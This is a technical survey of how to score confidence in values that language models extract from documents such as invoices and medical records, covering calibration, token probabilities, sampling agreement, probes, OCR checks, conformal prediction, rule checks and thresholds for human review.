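| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Deliberately difficult documents with every value right | 61% | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 (2026) |

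## Attaching a confidence score to each field

An error rate describes a whole set of documents, but a hospital or bank also needs to know which values in a particular record are likely to be wrong. A confidence score estimates the probability that a field's value is correct. Software can compute one from the model's stated confidence, its token probabilities, its internal activations, repeated runs, or a separate OCR reading of the page. These signals differ greatly in how well they predict errors. Most also need correcting on labelled examples before a score of 0.9 means that nine in ten values with that score are right.

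### How to judge a score

Calibration is the agreement between scores and observed accuracy. Suppose an insurer checks 1,000 fields whose scores take only two values.

| Score | Fields | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 800 | 760 | 95% | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of fields:

0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.044

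Real scores take many values, so software first sorts them into bins, often ten of equal width. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* that a very overconfident model puts nearly all its scores in the top few bins, leaving too few in the others to measure. They prefer the adaptive calibration error, which uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

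A score can have a low ECE and still fail to separate right values from wrong ones. In the example, 88% of all the values are right, so a program that gave every field a score of 0.88 would have an ECE of zero but be useless for choosing which fields to check. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

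The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right value and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower Brier score is better.

| Scores given to the 1,000 fields | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.70 | 0.044 | 0.77 | 0.089 |
| 0.95 and 0.60, after correction | 0 | 0.77 | 0.086 |
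| 0.88 for every field | 0 | 0.50 | 0.106 |

Correcting the two scores to match the observed accuracy removes the calibration error but does not change the AUROC, because the fields stay in the same order.

### The model's stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask in the prompt for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each value. This adds a few extra tokens and works with any model, but models tend to give high numbers whether or not the values are right.

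In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) asked models about chest X-rays and told them to state their confidence. Qwen2-VL reported 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those contained a hallucination. The expected calibration error was 0.411 for GPT-5.1 and 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash. Interpreting an X-ray is much harder than copying an invoice total, so stated confidence might work better on documents.

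A model's stated confidence is a weak signal of whether a field is correct. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) measured an AUROC of 0.692 for GPT-4o's stated confidence on invoices. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) got between 0.55 and 0.74 with two newer models on invoices and advertising order forms. Changing the prompt is unlikely to fix this. Byun and colleagues tried several wordings on medical images, including step-by-step reasoning and a warning about penalties for errors, and none consistently improved calibration. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated either.

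### Token probabilities

Some providers return the probability of each token along with the output. The usual score for a value of *n* tokens is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

score = exp((log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Scoring a field by the geometric mean of its token probabilities adds almost nothing to the cost, but the mean can hide one doubtful token. Suppose a bank account number has 12 tokens, and the model gives 11 of them a probability of 0.99 and one a probability of 0.6. The score is 0.95, even though a single wrong digit would make the number useless. The lowest token probability, 0.6, would be a better warning.

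In Kumar's experiment, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.705. A trained classifier that also used the lowest probabilities and their spread, taken from two differently worded requests, reached 0.880. These results support the conclusion that the average fails as a guide to errors, but not Kumar's broader conclusion that token probabilities do.

You can't detect every error even with the full set of probabilities. A model that copies a net total into the gross field may assign a probability near 100% to every digit. Models also learn to assign higher probabilities to common values, as when one reads the smudged 7 mg dose as 5 mg with 87% confidence. Constrained decoding can inflate the score further, because it rules out answers such as "illegible" and rescales the probabilities of those that remain.

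The same model can be too confident on one kind of document and too cautious on another. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) had GPT-4.1 extract drug names, conditions and other details from American drug labels and chest X-ray reports. Its token probabilities were mostly too low on the labels, which follow a standard structure, and too high on the free-text reports. The model was also overconfident on the labels' section about use in children, where only 74.3% of the extracted details were correct. A correction fitted to drug labels could therefore make the confidence scores on radiology reports less accurate.

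### Agreement across repeated samples

Another approach is to run the model several times at a temperature above zero and use the share of runs that return the most common value as the confidence score. Five runs cost about five times as much as one. They also produce only a handful of possible scores, which makes it hard to rank fields finely.

Running the model several times costs more but helped little in either invoice study. In Kumar's study, five samples gave an AUROC of 0.744, compared with 0.705 for average token probability. In Jin and colleagues' tests, agreement scored between 0.54 and 0.73, usually slightly worse than the confidence the model stated in a single run.

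Semantic entropy is a version of this method for answers that models can word in many ways. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group answers by meaning and measure how widely they spread across the groups. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all groups. Suppose five runs give an invoice date as "3 May 2026", "03.05.2026", "May 3, 2026", "5 March 2026" and "5 March 2026". The first three form one group and the last two another, so the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and the entropy is 0.67. If all five dates meant the same, the entropy would be zero.

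For most fields, converting values to a standard form does this grouping more reliably. Kumar considers semantic entropy a poor fit for reading text, where a value has to be exact, and so do Yao and colleagues. If two invoice numbers differ by one digit, there is no difference in meaning for a language model to judge.

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily. It can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model drops the minus sign on one supplier's credit notes in 99% of runs. Five runs will all return the wrong amount about 95% of the time, and the field will get the highest possible confidence score. Running the model 100 times wouldn't help, because more runs only give a more precise estimate of how often the model returns that amount. The procedure never compares the amount with the page.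 Repetition mainly catches values where two tokens were almost equally probable.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on science and trivia questions. They drew 15 extra answers to each question that a model got wrong, and separated errors that stayed the same from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the constant ones, which is about chance. The low score on constant errors is almost true by definition, because the team selected those errors for their agreement. The more informative result is that the AUROC of token probabilities also fell, from 0.65–0.86 on varying errors to 0.46–0.63 on constant ones.

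Varying errors became much rarer as models grew from a few billion parameters to about 70 billion, while constant errors stayed about as common. If the same is true of document extraction, agreement will become a less useful signal as models improve, because a growing share of the remaining errors will be constant ones, which agreement can't detect.

### Classifiers on internal activations

As a model writes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether an extracted value is right. To build one, a team collects the hidden states for a few thousand fields, labels each value as right or wrong, and trains the classifier on these examples. Running the trained probe takes very little compute. However, the team needs access to the model's hidden states, which rules out models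 available only through a provider's interface.

Yao and colleagues trained probes on two open vision-language models that answered questions about text in images and videos. The best version, which combined the votes of probes on five layers, made 7.6% more correct decisions about when to answer and when to abstain than the best other method. The most useful layers were in the middle of the network, which suggests that some evidence of uncertainty inside the model is lost before the final output.

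Probes can also detect some of the errors that repetition misses. Probes had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.86 on Tan and colleagues' constant errors, well above that of token probabilities but lower than the probes' 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors.

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (August 2026) found that a model's confidence can change while its answers stay exactly the same, even to the point that wrong answers rank above right ones. They tested deliberate manipulation, so the finding doesn't show that ordinary scans have this effect. It does show that a confidence score can go wrong independently of the answer, so a company that receives documents from strangers shouldn't rely on a score from inside the model as its only safeguard.

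### Agreement with independent OCR

Separate OCR software can provide evidence that doesn't come from the language model. A program searches the OCR text for the extracted value, counts how many characters differ from the closest match, and records the OCR engine's confidence score for that part of the page. This takes one OCR pass per page, however many fields the schema has.

Kumar compared this signal with the others on invoices. The table shows results on 267 test fields, of which GPT-4o got 73% right. The classifiers were trained on 1,072 other fields.

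| Signal | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 | 0.213 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 | 0.253 |
| Agreement of five samples | 0.744 | 0.075 | 0.183 |
| Classifier on token probabilities | 0.880 | 0.180 | 0.162 |
| Classifier on OCR signals | 0.896 | 0.197 | 0.141 |
| Classifier on all signals | 0.928 | 0.199 | 0.136 |
| Classifier on all signals, recalibrated | 0.926 | 0.034 | 0.094 |

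Stated confidence and average token probability both did worse than giving every field a score of 0.73, which would have produced a Brier score of about 0.195 without using any information about individual fields. OCR signals did slightly better than token probabilities, but with so few fields the difference could easily be chance.

The full classifier also compared two readings by the same model. With one prompt, the model looked for each field by name, and with the other, it listed whatever values stood out on the page. A value is less trustworthy if the model gives it only when it has a field to fill.

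Kumar reports that the full classifier was 99.1% accurate on the 80% of fields with the highest scores. That can't be right, because only 73% of all the values were correct, so even a perfect ranking would reach only about 92%.

Like any search of the page, OCR agreement doesn't detect when a value that appears in the document has been put in the wrong field. A correct value may also fail to match because the OCR engine misread it or the model changed its format. To catch misplaced values, Jin and colleagues' system finds earlier documents with a similar layout and checks whether the value is where that field usually appears. Combining position with image quality, OCR agreement and simple content rules gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.996. The highest figures came from synthetic invoices with clean, repetitive templates, and the method has less evidence to use when a new supplier's layout is unlike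 any in the archive.

### Recalibrating on labelled examples

A team can correct a miscalibrated score by fitting a curve to labelled fields. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts the raw score into a probability. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Temperature scaling stretches or compresses all the scores by a single factor. This temperature is separate from the setting that controls sampling.

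On open-ended medical questions, Platt scaling cut the ECE of Byun and colleagues' models from 0.419 to 0.042. The AUROC for Qwen3-VL-8B stayed at 0.710, since Platt scaling's curve can't change the order of the answers. Improving the order takes new information, and the model's AUROC rose to 0.771 when the team added signs of whether an answer depended on the image.

Recalibration also helps when a classifier moves to a new kind of document. Kumar applied the invoice classifier to receipts without retraining it. The AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.858, so the classifier kept most of its ability to rank fields, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.237. Fitting a correction on about 660 labelled receipt fields reduced the ECE to 0.025 on the rest.

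### VERDICT: separate scores for the value and its location

A reviewer who checks an amount wants to see where on the page it came from, and that location can also be wrong. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system from the software company Quantiphi that gives each field two scores, one for the value and one for the location of its evidence.

An unmodified Gemini 3 Flash extracts the values. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, then receives the page and the extracted values and writes the coordinates of a box around each one. Finally, a small classifier computes the two scores from the probabilities of the coordinate tokens, the small model's hidden states, visual features of the boxed area, and a check of whether OCR finds the value inside the box. The team can use the small model's internal states because it is open, while Gemini's are unavailable.

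The team trained the classifier on about 75,000 fields from invoices and other business documents. They tested it on 15,291 fields from similar documents and on two document types that were not in the training data: shareholding notices and registration forms for foreign agents. They tried the locating model with its original weights and after fine-tuning it to find evidence, using 10,500 documents. The table shows the AUROC for some of the combinations.

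| Score | Locating model | Signals used | Familiar documents | Shareholding notices | Foreign-agent forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Original | Token probabilities | 0.730 | 0.451 | 0.690 |
| Value | Original | With internal states | 0.914 | 0.543 | 0.795 |
| Location | Fine-tuned | Token probabilities | 0.759 | 0.644 | 0.714 |
| Location | Fine-tuned | With internal states | 0.861 | 0.598 | 0.697 |
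| Location | Fine-tuned | Token probabilities and OCR check | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.765 |

On familiar documents, internal states raised the AUROC for the value from 0.730 to 0.914. They still helped on the shareholding notices, but the AUROC was only 0.543, barely better than guessing. Adding internal states to the fine-tuned model's location score worsened the results on both new document types. The OCR check remained much more reliable on those types, presumably because a match between the value and the boxed text means the same thing on any form.

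The value score still separated right values from wrong ones when the original model drew the wrong box, with an AUROC of 0.918 across 8,854 such fields. When asked to judge each value as right or wrong, the same small model was correct for 69.1% of fields, while calling every value right would have scored 60.0%. A classifier trained on its hidden states during the same task reached an AUROC of 0.929, so the hidden states contained far more information about errors than the model's answers did.

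The value score was less reliable for fields that resembled another field in the schema, such as one of several dates. AUROC was 0.05 to 0.13 lower for these fields.

#### What about 120 labelled fields can restore

The hidden states still contained information about errors on the new documents. The team fitted a simple formula to one layer's hidden states on familiar documents, and it predicted wrong locations on the shareholding notices no better than chance (0.493). When they fitted the same kind of formula to the notices themselves, it scored 0.911. The hidden-state values that indicated an error had changed, so the classifier needed new examples.

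Training the existing classifier further on just over a hundred labelled fields improved the location score. Its AUROC rose from 0.641 to 0.905 with 117 fields from ten shareholding notices, and from 0.675 to 0.829 with 124 fields from 50 foreign-agent forms. Starting from the existing classifier worked better than training a new one on the same fields.

The value score rose from 0.605 to 0.799 on the shareholding notices but fell from 0.841 to 0.745 on the foreign-agent forms, where it was still only 0.769 after 358 labelled fields. A team that adapts a classifier this way should hold back some labelled documents to check that both scores have improved.

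#### The base-rate trap

The study's best confidence metrics came from its least useful system. On the shareholding notices, the original locating model drew the right box for only 1.9% of fields. The classifier, using all its signals, correctly gave nearly every location a very low score, which produced an AUROC of 0.980 and an ECE of 0.006 for the location score. But at a threshold of 0.5, coverage (the share of fields accepted without review) was 1%, and only 64% of the accepted locations were right.

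Both metrics were accurate, since the few correct boxes ranked near the top and the low scores matched the low success rate. But a buyer who saw only those two numbers would still choose a system that leaves people to find 99% of the locations themselves. Harikrishnan and colleagues therefore report coverage together with precision, the share of accepted fields that are right.

| Fine-tuned model, threshold of 0.80 | Familiar documents | Shareholding notices | Foreign-agent forms |
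|---|---|---|---|
| Location: coverage | 77% | 63% | 31% |
| Location: precision | 94.1% | 67.8% | 77.5% |
| Value: coverage | 52% | 45% | 23% |
| Value: precision | 92.7% | 83.5% | 97.0% |

On the shareholding notices, every accepted location had a score of at least 0.80, yet fewer than 68% were correct. A threshold that works on invoices can fail badly on another form. Temperature scaling with 100 labelled fields reduced the expected calibration error in all eight tests on new document types, but the error was still between 0.069 and 0.354.

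The same pattern appeared with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the extractor instead of Gemini, which suggests that the change of documents caused the problem. Two limits matter for medical and financial use. Invented values were too rare in the test to study, so the results apply mostly to other kinds of error. The scoring also ignored only differences in capitalization and spacing, so some of the "errors" may have been other formatting differences, which are probably easier to predict than a misread digit.

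### Conformal prediction

A recalibrated score is still only an estimate. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to turn almost any score, even a badly calibrated one, into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate. The set is larger when the model is less certain.

Suppose a company wants the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time. It takes 99 labelled fields and gives each a number that is high when the model rated the right answer as unlikely. The 90th smallest number becomes the cut-off. For a new field, the set contains every answer whose number is no higher than the cut-off. If the new field comes from the same source as the others, the number for its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, in which case the set contains the right answer. *Document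 Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) gives the general rule. With *n* labelled examples and a permitted error rate *α*, the cut-off is the smallest number at or above a share (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)/*n* of the examples.

This is called a coverage guarantee. "Coverage" here means how often the set contains the right answer, not the share of fields accepted without review. The guarantee requires the labelled and new documents to be exchangeable, which means that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. If a company labels a random sample of an archive, this condition holds for the rest of the archive. It may not hold for next year's invoices, because suppliers redesign their forms and new suppliers arrive.

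Rombach and Mehdiyev applied the method to photographed receipts in *Beyond Accuracy*, which shares its main title with the study of bank cheques. They used LayoutLMv2, an older kind of model that gives each word a label such as price, date or tip. They set the cut-off using 4,074 words from 100 receipts, allowing 2% errors, and tested it on 472 other receipts. The sets of possible labels contained the right one 98.3% of the time, and 70% of the sets contained only one label, which makes those words candidates for automatic processing.

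The guarantee holds on average, so the error rate can be higher for rare fields. The sets contained the right label for 99.5% of product prices but only 93.1% of tip amounts. Errors also add up across a page, so 41% of the receipts had at least one word whose right label was missing from its set. Stricter error limits soon became impractical. At a limit of 0.5%, the average set contained 12 labels and none contained just one.

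A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of labels, so studies usually apply the idea to the simpler decision of whether to accept a value or send it to a person. *Relational Deep Dive* (2025) does this for values that a model extracts into tables, and accepts a value only if "correct" is the only label left in the set. Its guarantee covers the share of wrong values that the method flags, again assuming exchangeability.

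Shrestha and Kim instead aimed to limit the share of accepted values that are wrong. On the X-ray reports they allowed 10%, but 12.4% of the details accepted from GPT-4.1 and 13.0% of those from Llama 4 Maverick were wrong. Their rule picks the lowest threshold at which the error rate in the labelled half of the data is within the limit. That leaves no margin for chance, so a small overshoot on new data is unsurprising. An average error rate can also hide a section with many errors. On their drug labels, only 2.3% of the details were wrong overall, so with a single limit of 5% the method accepted everything, including the section on children, where a quarter were wrong. When each section had its own limit, the method accepted nothing from that section.

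Jin and colleagues at OCBC use a stricter procedure that adds a margin for chance. With errors limited to 10% of accepted fields, it accepted 49% to 72% of fields using their combined score, and the observed error rate stayed within the limit. Using only the model's stated confidence, it accepted between 0.1% and 7%. Conformal methods can stop a poor score from letting errors through, but only by sending nearly every field to a person. The 10% limit is also far too loose for payments, since it would allow up to 100 wrong amounts in every 1,000 accepted.

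## Checking values automatically

Once a model has filled a record, ordinary software can check the values against rules, sums, other documents and the source page at almost no cost. A second model can also extract the same fields for comparison, but this costs about as much as the first extraction. Any value that fails a check is worth reviewing, though these checks can miss errors.

Lonkar's invented business documents can illustrate each check. In one invoice, Northstar Components bills Meridian Retail Services 51,000.00 rupees for sensor modules and 9,750.00 for calibration and freight. The subtotal is 60,750.00, the tax is 10,772.50, and the total of 71,522.50 is due on 17 November 2026. The table shows errors a model might make on this invoice. Each error in the last column would fail the check in the next row.

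| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range | A due date in month 19 | A total of 77,522.50 |
| Arithmetic | A total of 77,522.50 | Line items of 57,000.00 and 3,750.00, which also add up to 60,750.00 |
| Comparison with the purchase order | The two wrong line items | A due date of 11 November |
| Search of the page | A due date of 11 November | The customer's tax number in the supplier's field |
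| Second model | The customer's tax number in the supplier's field | The same mistake, if both models make it |

### Format and range rules

A format rule rejects a value of the wrong type, and a range rule rejects one outside plausible limits, such as an invoice total larger than any the company has paid. Some identifiers, such as IBANs, contain check digits. To test an IBAN, software moves the first four characters to the end, converts letters to numbers and divides by 97. The remainder must be 1, so the test catches any single wrong digit. It can't detect a valid IBAN that belongs to someone else.

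Models usually write well-formed values, so these rules catch few of their errors. In the confidence classifier that Jin and colleagues built at OCBC, image, text and layout signals accounted for 88% of the influence on the score. Content rules and agreement with a second model together accounted for the other 12%. The test documents contained no identifiers with check digits, and the team expects rules to help more where these are common.

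### Sums

On an invoice, the line items should add up to the subtotal, and the subtotal plus tax should equal the total. On a bank statement, each balance should equal the previous one plus money in minus money out. Meridian's invented statement shows a balance of 2,610,250.00, then a payroll payment of 480,000.00, then a balance of 2,130,250.00. If the model drops the payment's minus sign, the calculated balance is 960,000.00 too high. Checking every row, rather than only the opening and closing balances, also shows where the error is.

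Sums can test values extracted from an archive that has no reference records. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) used sums to check data from seven volumes of budget documents from the Indian state of Karnataka. The software added up figures within each table and compared totals that appeared in more than one table, so the team could trace a failed check to a particular page and row.

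Two misreadings will rarely cancel out by chance. A more likely problem is that the model calculates the totals instead of reading them. If it misreads 51,000.00 as 57,000.00 and the printed totals are faint, it may write a subtotal of 66,750.00 and a total of 77,522.50, and the amounts will still add up. Jin and colleagues' prompt told the models that the gross amount equals net plus tax. This helps a model tell the amounts apart, but it could also encourage the model to calculate one of them, which would weaken the check.

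Swapping the subtotal and the tax leaves the total unchanged too. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) describes a system that also requires the tax rate to be between 0 and 100%. That rule would catch the swap because it implies a rate of 564%.

Two of the same system's settings weaken its checks. It accepts sums within 0.5%, so an error of 350 rupees in Northstar's total would pass. It also skips the check when any field in the sum is empty, so a model that omits the tax can still produce a "valid" invoice. Software should record skipped checks separately from passed ones.

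A correctly copied value can fail a check because the document is wrong. If Northstar had mistakenly printed a total of 71,252.50, a perfect extraction would fail the sum check. The rule can also be wrong. At India's standard tax rate of 18%, the tax on this subtotal would be 10,935.00, so a rule that requires that rate would flag the invoice. But the printed tax is correct if the second line consists of 8,500 for calibration, taxed at 18%, and 1,250 for freight, taxed at 5%.

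The share of checks passed is therefore a poor substitute for accuracy. *Invoice Information Extraction* reports that one extractor got 94% of fields right and passed 93% of consistency checks, but the similarity means little because checking sums catches a wrong tax amount but not a wrong address.

### Dates and other documents

Date rules compare fields within a record. For example, an invoice date should come before the due date, and a patient's treatment should start after their birth.

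Comparing documents can expose amounts that are wrong but consistent with one another. Lonkar's set includes a remittance advice, which lists the invoices that a payment covers. It gives the gross amount of Northstar's invoice as 71,522.50, so an extracted total of 77,522.50 would fail the check. The rule has to compare the invoice total with the gross amount, not the amount paid. Meridian paid 24,280.00 on another invoice for 24,780.00 after a deduction, so comparing that total with the payment would raise a false alarm.

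The other document also has to be independent of the extracted record. Meridian issues the remittance advice, and if its software fills it in from that record, the advice will repeat any error. A purchase order written before the invoice arrived is better evidence. Even then, a mismatch doesn't establish which document is wrong, as the errors in Nachbar and colleagues' hospital database showed.

### LAVA

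*LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that extracts information and checks it against business rules. The test used about 1,000 scanned documents from Canadian mortgage applications, including tax forms and bank statements. Staff at the bank BMO supplied several dozen rules, and experts determined the correct results by hand.

LAVA first converts each document into text with tags that preserve its tables and sections. A language model then separates the arithmetic rules from the rest. For each arithmetic rule, the model writes a formula, ordinary software calculates the result, and another model call checks whether the formula matches the rule. If it doesn't, the model gets up to two more attempts. For any other rule, the model judges the document directly. The paper calls this part a "symbolic reasoner", but it is a prompted language model and can make the usual mistakes.

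The table shows the percentage of answers that did not exactly match the experts' answers.

| Type of rule | Full system | Without the calculator | With page images instead of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding content | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Conditional logic | 3 | 3 | 65 |
| Logic with several steps | 28 | 29 | 67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Arithmetic with conditions | 7 | 56 | 66 |

The calculator made a large difference to arithmetic with conditions. But it can't correct a misread amount, and the last column shows that results also depended heavily on input quality. All versions used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and newer models would probably need the calculator less. The documents are private, so outside teams can't repeat the test.

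### Searching the page for evidence

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes software that looks for each extracted value in the source document. It tries an exact match, a close match, and a search near an expected label such as "Total:". Close matching works for company names but is dangerous for amounts, because 77,522.50 differs from 71,522.50 in only one of nine characters.

Many wrong values can pass such a search. On Jin and colleagues' advertising order forms, 98% of the values from each of two models were on the page, but only about 63% were correct, so at least a third were on the page but marked wrong. Some of these may not be real mistakes, because the team fitted the forms into an invoice schema. For instance, it treated the start of an advertising campaign as the "issue date", which even a careful reader could get wrong. Other mistakes were clearer, such as giving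 the time a page was printed as the issue date.

Searching for the label as well as the value catches more of these errors. For Northstar's total, the quoted evidence should include both "total due" and the amount, and software should confirm that they appear together on the page.

### Extraction by a second model

A second model may expose errors that the first makes every time, which repeated runs of the first would miss. Software should normalise the two models' values before comparing them, or it will flag harmless differences in wording. In *From API to Action*, Young, Fonseca and Poston (2026) had models from four firms extract details of brain stimulation from 67 clinical trial records. The models agreed on the target brain region only 48.6% of the time when the text had to match exactly, but 97.0% when answers were compared by meaning.

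Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, combined models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models extracted 18 details, such as the date of diagnosis and current treatment, from each of 30 German outpatient reports on multiple sclerosis. The system accepted a value if at least two models gave it.

| Source of the values | Differences from the reference, out of 540 |
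|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 60 |
| o3-mini | 52 |
| Consensus of the three | 36 |
| Neurologists | 22 |

The consensus had about 30% fewer errors than the best single model. But all three models gave different answers for only three values, while for 36 values at least two models agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. If the models' errors had been independent, at least two would have been wrong together on only about 17 values. Voting helped much more with some fields than others. For patients' other medication, the three models made 5, 9 and 11 errors, and the consensus made 4. For walking aids, they made 5, 6 and 7, and the consensus made 6. Voting didn't help there because the models all had trouble telling whether a patient didn't use a walking aid or the report just didn't mention one.

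The team then reviewed the differences and judged that 8 of the consensus's 36 were real errors, compared with 11 of the neurologists' 22. The error rates were therefore about 1.5% and 2.0%, a gap small enough to be chance. The team didn't review the single models' differences, so the study doesn't show how much voting reduced real errors. They had also refined the prompt over nine rounds on the same 30 reports, so accuracy on new reports would probably be lower.

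### Why agreement overstates certainty

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models get exactly the same fields wrong. The table shows the result for two models that each get 2% of fields wrong.

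| Correlation | Both models wrong | Fields per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 400 |
| 0.25 | 0.53% | 5,300 |
| 0.4 | 0.82% | 8,200 |
| 1 | 2% | 20,000 |

Measured correlations are well above zero. Gorbett and colleagues found an average of 0.25 for the text answers of 15 open models judging whether statements were true. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found 0.38 and 0.46 on two sets of test questions. Its 15 models included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from 2026.

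At a correlation of 0.4, the two models would be wrong together about 20 times as often as independent models. The second model would be right on 59% of the fields the first got wrong, so it is still a useful check. Each additional model helps less. Kohli calculates that the nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together.

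Comparing two models' values catches an error only when the values differ, and models that are both wrong often give the same value. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87% on questions about Colombian law. On those questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

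Choosing models from different firms helps only a little. In Chen's broader test, the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different firms.

Most of these tests used exam-style questions, on which models make far more errors than on clean invoices, so the correlations may not carry over to extraction. The closest evidence comes from Naghavi, Hagmann and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata*. They used two OCR models to read handwritten records of Roman pottery, then extracted fields with either fixed rules or a language model. The two OCR models shared 60% of their errors when fixed rules extracted the fields and 71% when the language model did. If the errors had been independent, the overlap would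 have been roughly a tenth at most. The OCR models had been trained on the same 57 records, which probably increased the overlap. Even where all four combinations of OCR model and extraction method agreed, 1.3% of values were wrong.

Two extraction models are likely to make some of the same errors because they process the same smudged text, use the same unclear field definitions and have learned similar patterns of common values. A company can measure these shared errors by running both models on its reference records and counting how often they return the same wrong value.

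### Why a check should flag a value, not repair it

Some systems correct values that fail a check. *Automated Invoice Data Extraction* (2025) describes one that automatically fixes OCR errors, particularly in numbers. Automatic correction is risky because a failed sum check doesn't show which number is wrong.

If the model misread Northstar's first line item as 57,000.00 but copied everything else correctly, software that recalculates the totals from the line items would replace the correct subtotal and total with wrong ones. The amounts would then add up, and the record would show no sign of the error. If Northstar itself had printed the wrong total, recalculating it would put a number in the record that appears nowhere on the invoice, and could hide an overcharge.

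Choosing between two models' readings is safer, since both may come from the page. Jin and colleagues' system keeps the value with the higher confidence score when its models disagree. This raised the share of fields it could accept on real invoices from about 43% to 49%, with errors limited to 10% of accepted fields. The record should still keep the rejected reading and mark the field as disputed. Software can likewise store a suggested correction beside the original value, with the name of the check that failed.

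## Deciding which values a person checks

Confidence scores and automatic checks show which values are doubtful, but an organisation still has to decide how doubtful a value must be before a person checks it. That threshold depends on the harm an error would cause, the work a check takes, and the share of errors the reviewer catches. Reviewers may catch most errors of one kind and few of another, so a record can still contain errors after a person has checked it.

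### The trade-off between coverage and errors

Raising the confidence threshold lowers the error rate among accepted values but leaves more values for people to check. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on land registers in Bangladesh. Their model reads the record number and plot numbers on each index page. A page's confidence is the lowest probability the model gave to any token in those values. The table shows the results at three thresholds, with the last two columns scaled to 10,000 pages.

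| Threshold | Coverage | Accepted pages with every value right | Wrong pages accepted | Pages left to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 73.0% | 98.6% | 102 | 2,700 |
| 0.99 | 52.8% | 99.3% | 37 | 4,720 |
| 0.999 | 12.6% | 99.9% | 1 | 8,740 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 adds about 2,000 accepted pages, of which about 65 (roughly 3%) are wrong. The average error rate for all accepted pages is still only 1.4%, but that average includes thousands of easy pages that the higher threshold accepted anyway. A team considering a lower threshold should therefore look at the error rate among the added pages.

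The Bangladeshi system uses the 0.99 threshold, but a reviewer still quickly checks the accepted pages. The reviewer sees the values in large type beside the scan and presses one key to confirm them. Reviewers check all other pages field by field.

Coverage is lower on harder documents. On real invoices, Jin and colleagues could accept 66.5% of fields when they allowed up to 20% of the accepted fields to be wrong, but only 28.1% when they allowed up to 5%. A bank that could tolerate only one error in 1,000 would probably have to review nearly everything.

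A threshold can also let through more errors on new documents than on those a team used to set it. When Munim and colleagues picked the lowest threshold that gave 99% accuracy in one group of villages, it gave 98.7% in another. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found a larger gap on question answering. With one type of score, a threshold set for 97% accuracy gave 94.2%.

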